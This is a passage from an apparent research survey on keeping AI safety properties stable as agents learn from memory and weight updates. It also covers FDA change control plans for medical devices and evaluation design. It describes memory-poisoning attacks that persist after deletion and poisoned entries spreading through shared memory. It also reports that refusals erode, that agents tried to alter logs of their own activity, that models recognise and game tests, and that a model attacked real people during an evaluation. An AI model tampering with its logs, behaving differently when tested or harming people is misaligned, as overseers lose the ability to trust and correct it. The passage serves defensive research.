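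Chen and colleagues describe one test of a gate that uses such records. An agent built its skills from 30 task records, three of which attackers had supplied. A rule requiring support from more than one group of sources blocked all 25 skills that had support from only one. The records in the test were already correctly grouped, but attackers who coordinate could make theirs look independent.

**No gain in authority.** Chen and colleagues rank the roles an entry can play, from observation through evidence, task context and procedure to action. If a(m) is the rank of entry *m*, a simple rule for a new entry derived from m₁ to m_k is

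a(new) ≤ min(a(m₁), …, a(m_k))

A summary that combines a manager's instruction with a supplier's e-mail then has no more authority than the e-mail. The payment system can check the summary's rank and decline to act on it. By induction, no chain of summaries can turn the e-mail into an approval. The drawback is that authority can only fall, much as Soni's agent could tighten its own policy but not loosen it. A single web page in the context can therefore prevent a useful lesson from becoming a procedure until a person approves it.

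AuthMem-Bench, a benchmark covered in the survey, tests whether an agent acts on a remembered claim only when the claim's source permits it. Each pair of histories contains the same claim and leads to the same task, but only one of the two sources permits the agent to use the claim for that task. In one system, storing authority as a separate label reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero over 350 pairs, while success on authorised tasks stayed at about 40%. Describing the source in ordinary words helped less. The test covered only one cycle of writing a memory and using it, so it doesn't show whether labels survive repeated summarising.

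Neither property would have prevented the 45-point fall in the Qwen3-Coder agent's refusal rate. The agent's memories came from its own permitted work and contained no claims of authority, so they could satisfy both properties. The properties limit what a memory can authorise, but not how its text affects the model.

**Complete deletion.** If every entry has a recorded origin, the system can find everything that depends on a bad entry. Suppose a false note contributed to four summaries and a skill. The system must delete all five or rebuild them without the note. It can also restore a copy of the memory saved before the note existed, but then it loses every lesson learned since, unless it repeats the later updates.

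Deleting the original malicious content often doesn't stop an attack. Chen and colleagues report that 80% of the SkillJack attacks that worked through a skill persisted after the poisoned records behind that skill were deleted. In another attack, EVOMAL, agents imitated eight planted malicious skills when writing their own. Five rounds after the start, with the planted skills gone, agents based on Qwen3 were still writing and storing the malicious pattern in 68% of tasks, while agents based on two other models had returned to normal immediately.

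No benchmark in Chen and colleagues' comparison fully tests rollback or verified deletion, and only a few partly test either. The closest result comes from SafeEvolve, a system that retires unsafe skills. In the reported runs, the agents never retrieved a retired skill again, but they were not checked for remaining material derived from those skills. Even a complete record inside the memory system would not include files the agent had shared or e-mails it had sent.

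### Text memories and weight updates

A lesson is much easier to delete from a text memory than from a model's weights. A developer who keeps old versions of a model can go back to one, but this discards everything the model has learned since. Removing one lesson from the current weights is hard, because other lessons depend on the same weights. In a text memory, a person can delete the entry and then look for later entries based on it.

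Another advantage of fixed weights is that the agent's reference version is always available. A developer can send each request both to the agent and to a copy without memories, and decline if either refuses. The combined system will refuse each request at least as often as the reference version, however much the memory grows. This is an invariant as long as the agent cannot alter the copy or the rule. This method could have kept refusals of malicious code near 99% in the Qwen3-Coder experiment. The memory mitigations that Shao and colleagues tried there all relied on prompts instead.

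The method would not prevent the needless refund, because a copy without memories would not flag a question about exchange policy as harmful. The copy may also refuse a legitimate request when the justification, such as an agreement to test a company's defences, is in the memory. Running two models also costs more than running one.

Being able to read an agent's memories offers limited protection. Anyone who inspected the Qwen3-Coder agent's memories would probably have found ordinary software advice, with no sign that the agent had become less likely to refuse requests. These experiments also do not show that text memories do less damage than training. The 45-point fall in the refusal rate after three rounds was larger than the fall in any of the self-trained models, although the models and their starting rates differed too much for a direct comparison.

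Text also spreads more easily than weight updates, because a weight update fits only models with the same architecture, while almost any language model can read another agent's notes. Companies have good reasons to let agents share notes, since one agent's solution can save the others work, but sharing also spreads mistakes and attacks. Chen and colleagues describe how a poisoned entry in one agent's private memory can enter a shared memory and influence agents that never encountered the attacker. A monitor that reads only the messages between agents may miss the attack, because the harmful content travels through the memory.

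A defence called MAPLE-Guard checks entries when agents write them, retrieve them, move them into shared memory and reuse them. According to the survey, it reduced attack success from 38.2% to 0.9% on one benchmark and from 34.7% to 0.2% on another. These figures measure how well it blocks the spread of poisoned entries, but they don't measure whether it can clean up what agents have already derived from those entries.

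Sharing also makes complete deletion harder to guarantee. An entry must be deleted from every memory that received a copy, so each system must record where it sent its entries as well as where they came from. Within one company, the same software can keep these records for all agents. Once an entry reaches another company's agent, its original owner can ask for its removal but cannot enforce it.

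## Medical devices approved together with their future changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can now approve a medical device together with a list of future changes to it. The maker and the FDA agree beforehand what may change, what must stay true and how the maker will check. The maker has to convince the FDA that the changes are acceptable, whereas a company that lets its agents learn usually decides this for itself.

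In December 2024, MedTech Dive described the AI devices on the market as "locked", meaning that their algorithms cannot change over time. An adaptive device would keep learning in use. Under the ordinary rules, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new application. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* points out that such rules cause minor problems when a maker retrains its model occasionally, but major ones when the model learns in near real time.

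In 2019 the FDA proposed a remedy called the predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. Once the FDA has approved a plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without applying again. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives detailed advice, and the current edition, from August 2025, keeps the same three-part format for plans.

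### The three parts of a plan

The first part describes the modifications. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes, each of which the maker can test. A maker might plan to retrain the model on more data, accept images from another make of camera, or improve results for a group of patients that the original data covered poorly. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

The modification protocol then describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. The maker sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data separate from development. The tests compare each new version with both the original device (a reference gate) and the last modified version (a predecessor gate).

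If a new version fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records it and does not release the change. The maker may test again if an analysis shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan. This is sensible when a scanner was faulty, but it also gives a maker whose update narrowly failed a reason to look for such a fault.

The last part, an impact assessment, compares the device after each change with the unmodified device, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers the combined effect of all the changes. Suppose one change makes an alarm more sensitive and another lets the device accept noisier signals. Each may be harmless alone, but together they might cause so many false alarms that nurses stop responding.

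The guidance is not binding, and a maker can propose another approach. But if a maker departs from an approved plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

### What still needs a new submission

A maker generally has to apply again to make a significant change that isn't in the plan, to make a listed change by a different method, or to change the plan itself. The FDA illustrates the first case with an imaginary intensive-care monitor. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. After retraining, the maker finds that the model can also predict a patient's decline. The maker can't advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

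In another example, the maker of ventilator software carries out a listed change but has to judge the results against a reference standard other than the one in the protocol. That also requires a new submission, even if the new version is better.

The law also limits drift between products. Many devices reach the US market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change plan, the maker must compare the new device with the predicate as it was before any planned changes. Once the FDA clears a later application that includes those changes, the modified device can also serve as a predicate, giving makers a newer reference version. When reviewing that application, the FDA looks at the device's current performance but does not intend to review the adequacy of the planned changes again.

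### Automatic and local changes

The guidance covers changes made automatically by software as well as those made by people. The FDA regards automatic changes as more complex and says only that it "will consider" plans for them. It suggests that makers limit how far such updates can go. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that an authorised plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

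A plan must also state whether every device will get the same update or whether versions will differ between hospitals or patients. The maker has to explain which local conditions justify any local changes, and the labelling should describe the version each user has. The plan for the ventilator software, for example, allows retraining for patients with a particular condition at particular sites.

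Local versions are harder to test, because each site has fewer patients. If a device detects 80% of cases, a test on 1,000 patients with the disease measures that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, while a test on 40 measures it to within about 12. More versions also mean more chances of error. If 100 hospitals each tested a harmful update, and each test had a 5% chance of passing it, about five would install one.

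### A planned update to a lung-scan reader

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, reads computed tomography (CT) scans of the chest and indicates whether a patient probably has idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under that plan. Some of the researchers work for Imvaria.

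Version 1 used only the scan. The planned change added a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). The device combines the two networks' results, but if any of the extra information is missing, it uses version 1 instead.

The new version had to pass two kinds of test. The first set the same fixed minimums as for version 1: sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that the device detects, and specificity is the share of other patients that it correctly clears. The second test required both figures to be no more than 10 percentage points below version 1's. Imvaria ran both versions on the 300 patients from the study that had supported the original authorisation. None had been in the training data, and 83 had the disease.

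| Measure | Floor | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed. It found 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and wrongly flagged 26 of the others, compared with 29. These gains could easily be due to chance, but the tests only had to rule out a large drop in performance. If version 2 had failed for a reason Imvaria couldn't resolve, the FDA's advice would have been to record the failure and keep version 1 in use.

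A margin of ten percentage points is generous. If each update only had to stay within that margin of the previous version, sensitivity could fall from 41% to 11% in three updates, but the fixed floor prevents this.

The result is less certain for thin-slice scans of diagnostic quality, the kind Fibresolve is intended for. Among the 137 patients who had such scans, version 2's specificity was 84.5%, with a 95% interval from 76.0% to 90.4%, so this group alone doesn't establish that the specificity exceeds 80%. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the original patients is no substitute for a new, independent study.

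### How many devices have plans

Few makers have used predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had plans, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Public documents reported a modification protocol for 83% of these plans and an impact assessment for 72%.

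*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024, when 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) had plans. The two counts are hard to reconcile, since 28 plans in 2024 would leave only 15 for 2023 and 2025 together. The studies probably selected devices or identified plans differently, but in both, most AI devices have no plan.

### The European Union's rules

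The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. Under Article 43, any "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. If the system keeps learning after release, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider had already decided on it by the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

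*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must describe such changes. A provider could write "The model will retrain monthly on new scans", which describes a procedure but allows almost any result. A commitment such as "sensitivity will stay above 80% on this test set" would limit the result. The FDA asks for both the procedure and the performance the updated model must reach, and the same paper calls the FDA's plan the most developed regulatory model outside the EU.

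Article 15 adds a duty specific to high-risk systems that keep learning. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loops. For example, doctors might order biopsies mainly for patients a device has flagged. The confirmed cases would then enter the training data, while patients the device missed would often stay undiagnosed. A device retrained on these records would continue to miss the same kind of patient.

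Fibresolve's test set avoids this problem because its cases date from 2005 to 2018, before the device was on sale. But cases that old can't show whether a feedback loop began after release. Article 15 sets no numerical limit, so a provider would have to choose a measure of bias and a maximum value for it before anyone could treat the duty as an invariant.

These provisions do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws already cover.

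### How close a plan comes to an invariant

If a maker always follows its plan, every version it releases has passed the agreed tests, and this one property holds exactly however many updates it makes.

Patients depend on the device's true accuracy, which the tests establish only with a stated confidence. Imvaria's comparison allowed a 5% chance of accepting a version that was really 10 points worse, and such chances add up over a series of updates. The FDA asks makers how they will avoid learning too much from a test set they reuse, but it doesn't require them to limit the total chance of such errors across all updates.

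The floor also depends on the patients used to measure it. Fibresolve's 300 patients came from two US centres, and 86% of them were White. A hospital with different patients or newer scanners may see different results from the same software. The FDA therefore wants makers to supplement or replace old data and to monitor devices in use. When the test set changes, new scores can't be compared with old ones, but the maker can also run the stored original version on the new cases to get a comparable score.

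A new version can also perform worse in a small group without changing the average much. Among patients whose lung capacity was above 75% of the predicted value, each version of Fibresolve found only 11.8% of those with the disease. A version that found none of them could still have passed the overall tests, because this group accounts for very few of the correct detections. Imvaria compared the versions group by group, but many groups were too small for firm conclusions.

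The FDA partly anticipates such problems. It wants manufacturers to test specifications that a change might unintentionally affect, and it asks how they will ensure that improving sensitivity doesn't reduce specificity to an unacceptable level. But these tests cover only the properties that someone has thought to list.

### General-purpose models

The developer of a lung-scan reader can list everything that must stay true as it changes, because it gives one kind of answer about one kind of image. The developer of a general-purpose model can't, because the model can write code, advise patients and plan experiments. Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that rules built around a finished product may fit such models badly once they learn from use. An audit before release could find that a model is little help in making a biological weapon, but the model could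 later learn how to help through ordinary work in a university laboratory. If each user's copy learns separately, there will be at least as many models to regulate as users.

One reply, which Wilf-Townsend suggests, is for regulators to control how developers let their models learn, though it is uncertain whether anyone can permit some kinds of learning and block others. A plan for a general-purpose model could still list the permitted sources of training data and set minimum safety standards for a few dangerous capabilities and refusals, without claiming to cover everything. Certified updates, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues offer as evidence for regulators, could support parts of such a plan, but so far they cover only small networks or the last layers of larger ones.

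Regulators could also apply plans to a narrow product built on a general model, such as the purchasing agent with its payment limit, but this works only while the product stays narrow.

Continuous monitoring would catch some unplanned changes, and proposals for continuous certification build on that idea. Wilf-Townsend warns that monitoring each person's copy could seriously invade privacy.

Responsibility is harder to assign for general-purpose models than for medical devices. Imvaria designed its update, tested it and answers to the FDA for it. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race, a software company that adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent whose daily use unintentionally teaches it to discriminate again. The agent probably can't test for the change, and the developer, which could, no longer controls what the model learns.

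## Testing a system along its whole course of learning

Most experiments on refusals, conversations and memory compare a system at a few points, such as before and after training. That becomes impractical when each user's copy learns separately, because nobody can test every copy after every update. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose that evaluators study trajectories, the paths along which behaviour changes as a system gains experience. Evaluators would estimate which kinds of behaviour a system could develop and how likely each is, and try to predict how a particular copy's behaviour will change. Their paper reports no experiments.

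### The sandbox and the monitor

Evaluators would explore the possible paths before release, in a closed test environment called a sandbox. Many copies of the system would go through long histories of simulated use there and learn from them as they would after release. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause the learning to measure abilities and propensities such as the refusal rate.

The purchasing agent, for example, might go through one year of orders with impatient managers and another in which suppliers keep asking for payment in advance. Evaluators could script the orders so that they can repeat a history exactly or plant traps in it. But a script can't reproduce suppliers who change their offers because the agent has learned to chase discounts. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also want simulated people who react to the system, and histories in which the system picks its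 own next task.

The runs would also provide training data for a predictive monitor. Each example would contain the system's state at one moment, the inputs that followed, and its behaviour some time later. A program could learn from many examples to forecast how a deployed copy will behave next week. Pacchiardi and colleagues want these forecasts to be calibrated, so that if the monitor gives many copies a 10% chance of failure, about a tenth of them fail. The monitor should also raise an alarm when a copy becomes hard to predict or its inputs look like an attack. They cite Bigelow and colleagues' formula for how evidence adds up in a conversation as an early example.

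Developers already filter outputs, but they tune the filters on the released version of the system. These filters can miss a failure that appears only after further learning, or catch it only once the harmful tendency is established. A good forecast of such failures would give developers time to pause the learning.

### A test of one property

The proposal leaves the details of the tests open. To find out whether one property survives learning, a developer could proceed as follows:

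1. State the property as a number, such as "the model complies with fewer than 2% of harmful requests from this collection", and save the reference version.
2. Prepare several histories of use and run each on its own copy of the system.
3. Pause the learning at set points, duplicate the system's whole state, put the test requests to the duplicate and delete it.
4. Compare the results with the reference version's results on the same requests.
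5. Restore an earlier state and repeat the test.

Testing a duplicate, as Ding and colleagues did with coding sessions, keeps the original system from learning from the test. Fazl Barez, one of Pacchiardi's co-authors, warned in a January 2026 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that a system under continuous evaluation may learn to pass evaluations rather than to be safe. Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* raises the same concern. A developer who trains on usage records, as Cursor does, also has to keep test sessions out of them.

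The number of requests depends on the question. For a single version, as in the example of careless purchases, 300 independent trials without a failure put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Comparing two versions takes far more. Suppose the reference version complies with 1% of harmful requests and a later version with 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary 5% test, the standard formula gives

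n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

trials per version. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Putting the same requests to both versions can reduce the number. In the best case, where the later version fails on every request that the reference version fails on and on as many again, about 800 requests are enough.

With 20 histories and ten pauses in each, the developer has 200 versions to test. At 2,300 trials per version, that takes 460,000 trials. Even if learning changed nothing, about five of the 200 comparisons would wrongly signal a decline, so the developer also needs an error budget.

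The 2,300 requests measure a single copy well but provide little evidence about copies with different experiences, so the developer also needs to test many histories. If all 20 histories end without a breach, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 14% of such histories end in a breach. Lowering that figure to 1% takes about 300 histories without a breach, and the result applies to real users only if the simulated histories resemble theirs.

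The rollback test checks whether the developer saved the whole state. A complete copy must give the same output probabilities as before for the same input, since those depend only on the state and the input. If the restored system's behavior differs by more than chance would explain, the saved copy left something out, perhaps a file that the agent wrote on another machine. Even after a successful rollback, the same experiences could cause the same change again. To test whether suspected inputs caused the change, the developer can rerun the history from the restored state without them.

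### Small differences that grow

A monitor can forecast behaviour only if similar states and inputs lead to similar results, which they don't in a chaotic system. For example, if one of two identical purchasing agents gets a supplier's reply a minute late, it might record the supplier as slow and order elsewhere. It would then see different prices and make different mistakes, and after a few months the two agents might have little in common.

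If each update doubles the difference between two states, then after 20 updates a difference of one millionth has grown to about one. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten updates. Weather forecasters have this problem, although they know the governing equations well. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it plausible that language models' contexts, memories and weight updates behave similarly, but how common or severe this is remains an empirical question.

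One pair of runs that start almost identically and then diverge is enough to demonstrate this sensitivity. Ruling it out requires a proof covering every state the system can reach, because the pairs tested in the sandbox may all have come from a region where runs that start close together stay close.

An invariant can still hold when sensitivity to small differences makes forecasts unreliable. Edward Lorenz's equations for a simplified atmosphere are the standard example of chaos, yet it can be proved with a Lyapunov function that their solutions stay within a bounded region. Likewise, the two purchasing agents may end up with different suppliers and habits while the payment system enforces the same limit on both. A developer who has this kind of proof for a property doesn't need to forecast the system's trajectory to know that the property will hold.

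### Several stable end states

Learning may also settle into one of several attractors, which are regions of states that nearby trajectories approach and then stay close to. A Hopfield network, an early type of neural network that stores patterns, has one attractor for each pattern. If it starts near one stored pattern, it settles there, and testers learn nothing about the others from that run.

An agent's memory could work this way, because the entries the agent retrieves shape its behaviour, and its behaviour determines what it stores next. The sudden collapse of the customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation may have been a move from one attractor to another, but we can't rule out a temporary lapse from a single run. Users' reactions can help a system leave a bad pattern, or make it harder to leave if users reward the pattern.

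Tests can easily miss rare patterns. If 0.5% of ordinary histories lead to a harmful end state, there is a 61% chance that 100 independent runs will include none of them. An attacker can search for inputs that lead to that state instead of waiting for them to occur by chance, and the harmful behaviour may last long after the attacker has gone.

As with sensitivity, one run can prove that another attractor exists, but only a proof about the whole state space can show that the sandbox runs have reached them all. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that the boundaries between the regions that lead to different attractors can be fractal, with fine detail at every scale, which makes them very hard to map by sampling. A test for sensitivity can't show whether a system has several attractors, since a Hopfield network has many without being chaotic, and Lorenz's system is chaotic with only one.

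### Updates that shrink differences

Developers may be able to avoid both problems by design. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend looking for contractive update rules, under which two copies with the same experiences become more alike. Suppose one number, the percentage *z* of harmful requests that a copy complies with, describes its whole state, and each update changes it to

z/2 + 5

The halving discounts the past, and the 5 points represent a steady pressure from the job to comply. Two copies that start far apart then develop like this:

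| Updates | Copy A | Copy B | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 41.0% | 40.0 |
| 1 | 5.5% | 25.5% | 20.0 |
| 3 | 8.9% | 13.9% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 9.7% | 11.0% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 9.99% | 10.03% | 0.04 |

The difference halves with every update, so the early history soon stops mattering and the outcome is easy to forecast. Every copy ends at 10%, which is ten times copy A's original rate. If safety training gave copy A its good start, the contraction has erased the effect of that training along with every other difference between the two copies.

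Whether the shared end state is safe depends on what each update adds. If the job adds 1 point instead of 5, every copy ends at 2%. A copy at or below 3% then moves to at most 3/2 + 1 = 2.5%, so "at most 3%" is an invariant. It is not an invariant when the job adds 5 points, even though those updates are just as contractive. A developer therefore has to measure both the end state and the rate at which differences fade.

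Merging each new version with the original weights, which limits how far the weights can move, can also make updates contractive. If the developer keeps half of each version's change from the original weights, copies of the system move closer together as long as the training before each merge less than doubles the distance between them. Nobody has shown that training on real use meets this condition for a large language model.

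Where no contraction exists, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest limiting how much experience a system may accumulate, to keep it within the period for which forecasts are reliable. They also suggest circuit breakers that pause or reverse the learning when a monitor can no longer predict it. They accept that there may be no general-purpose design that avoids both chaos and multiple attractors, and argue that only experiments can show whether one exists.

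### Drift bounds and update logs

Barez's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes several controls for the period after release, though he considers none of them fully developed. One is a drift bound, which limits how far the system can move from the evaluated version before it must be evaluated again. The bound needs a measure of distance that tracks the safety property, and the size of an internal change doesn't track it reliably.

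Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to produce 138 versions. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 versions, while refusals largely survived in the other 54. Even in those 54, the internal activity just before the answer moved by a median of 0.84 times the original distance between the activity for harmful requests and for harmless ones. An alarm that responded to any large movement would therefore have gone off for many updates that left refusals largely intact.

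Barez also wants developers to log what a system learns from use. With a complete log, a developer can replay the system's history, find the point at which its behaviour changed and train a predictive monitor on real trajectories. But for weight updates, the log only lists the training examples. To find out which of them weakened refusals, the developer may have to repeat the training without some of them.

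The logs also have to be stored where the system can't alter them. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's finding that agents running on GPT-6 Astra had tried to alter records of their own activity. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in these cases, which helps an investigator, but a developer can't count on it being transparent.

### Checking the mechanism of refusal

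Barez's most ambitious idea is to check whether the internal mechanism that produces refusals is still there. If researchers had identified, say, 50 internal features that implement refusal, a program could inspect them after every batch of updates, using far less computation than thousands of test requests would. Barez hopes that such checks would also give early warning, because a mechanism might decay while the model still passes most tests.

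Cao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this. For each original model, they trained probes, simple classifiers that use the model's internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. In one comparison, Llama 3.1 8B explained how to plan a bank robbery after training on 1,600 general instructions, but still refused after the same amount of training on maths problems.

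At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. A check using the probes at that token would have passed this version, because its activations still distinguished harmful from harmless requests even though it had lost nearly all its refusals.

The change appeared a few tokens later, at the last token before the answer begins, where the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others. Within each of the eight models, every version with weakened refusals kept less of the separation than every other version. This is a strong result, given that the check doesn't use the models' answers.

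The cut-off has to come from the same model, though. Versions of Qwen3-32B with weakened refusals kept between 57% and 76% of their original separation, while one version of Gemma 3 12B kept only 42% and still counted as having preserved its refusals. The evidence also only partly supports using separation as an early warning. After 25 of 200 training steps, separation had fallen to 50%, close to its final 45%, while compliance had risen by 9 of its final 22 points. The internal change was further along than the change in behaviour, but a 9-point rise is large enough for an ordinary test to catch.

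Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked a related quantity, the "refusal direction", which is a model's average activity on malicious instructions minus its average on harmless ones. They recomputed it during fine-tuning and measured the cosine of the angle between the old and new directions, which is 1 if the direction hasn't changed and 0 if the two are at right angles. In all three models the direction drifted steadily, with the sharpest change early in training. A penalty on movement along the original direction reduced both the drift and the loss of safety, which suggests that the drift is one cause of that loss. Stronger penalties protected safety further but made the models learn less from the new task.

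When developers use such a penalty to train a model to keep an internal quantity constant, a constant value becomes weaker evidence that the model still refuses as it did before, so they need a separate check that is not used in training.

A single direction may also be too simple a description of how a model refuses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions that produce the same refusal rate but different styles of refusal, so a check on one can miss changes in another. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) shows that a coding model with a strong initial tendency to refuse can still go on to write harmful content. A check made just before the model answers can't detect this, so developers still have to read complete answers.

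Training can make the mechanism easier to preserve by adding backups. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that gave each of three models four to six directions that could induce refusals independently. Many of these directions stayed effective after later updates, but those updates were part of the same safety training, and updates from ordinary work might weaken them faster.

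### Models that recognise tests

All these comparisons of behaviour assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. Its December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

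A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses "evaluation invariance" to mean behaviour that stays the same whether or not a model believes it is in a test. In Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, a reviewer with access to the model's internal activity linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. But Anthropic said little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

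Experiments on other models have had mixed results. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for did, and a false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reported that one line about measuring behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating in a test environment from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one environment, but it suggests that the effect can change a lot between versions.

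Such a change would undermine a comparison with the reference version. Suppose that version complies with 1% of harmful requests in tests and 3% in use. If the gap stays at two points as the system learns, the tests will still show any rise in compliance. But if the system learns to recognise tests, compliance in use could rise to 10% while the test result stays at 1%. Barez describes how this could happen without any intent to deceive, because the formal, systematic questions in tests differ from users' casual ones.

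A long sandbox run also gives a model more opportunities to notice that its users are simulated. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a system which picks its own tasks might then explore differently, making its history unrepresentative. A model can also cause harm by mistaking real people for simulated ones. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people outside the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it suspects a simulation.

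A developer can measure evaluation invariance at every pause by giving each request to two copies of the system and telling only one copy that the request is a test. Chan recommends this general kind of check, called a metamorphic test, for systems that keep learning, because it needs no answer key. It only checks that the response stays the same after a change that shouldn't matter, such as from day to night for a self-driving car. For a model that suspects a test in 96% of runs, however, both versions of the request may look like tests. Comparing behavior in tests with behavior in real use is more informative, and OpenAI has started to track that gap directly.
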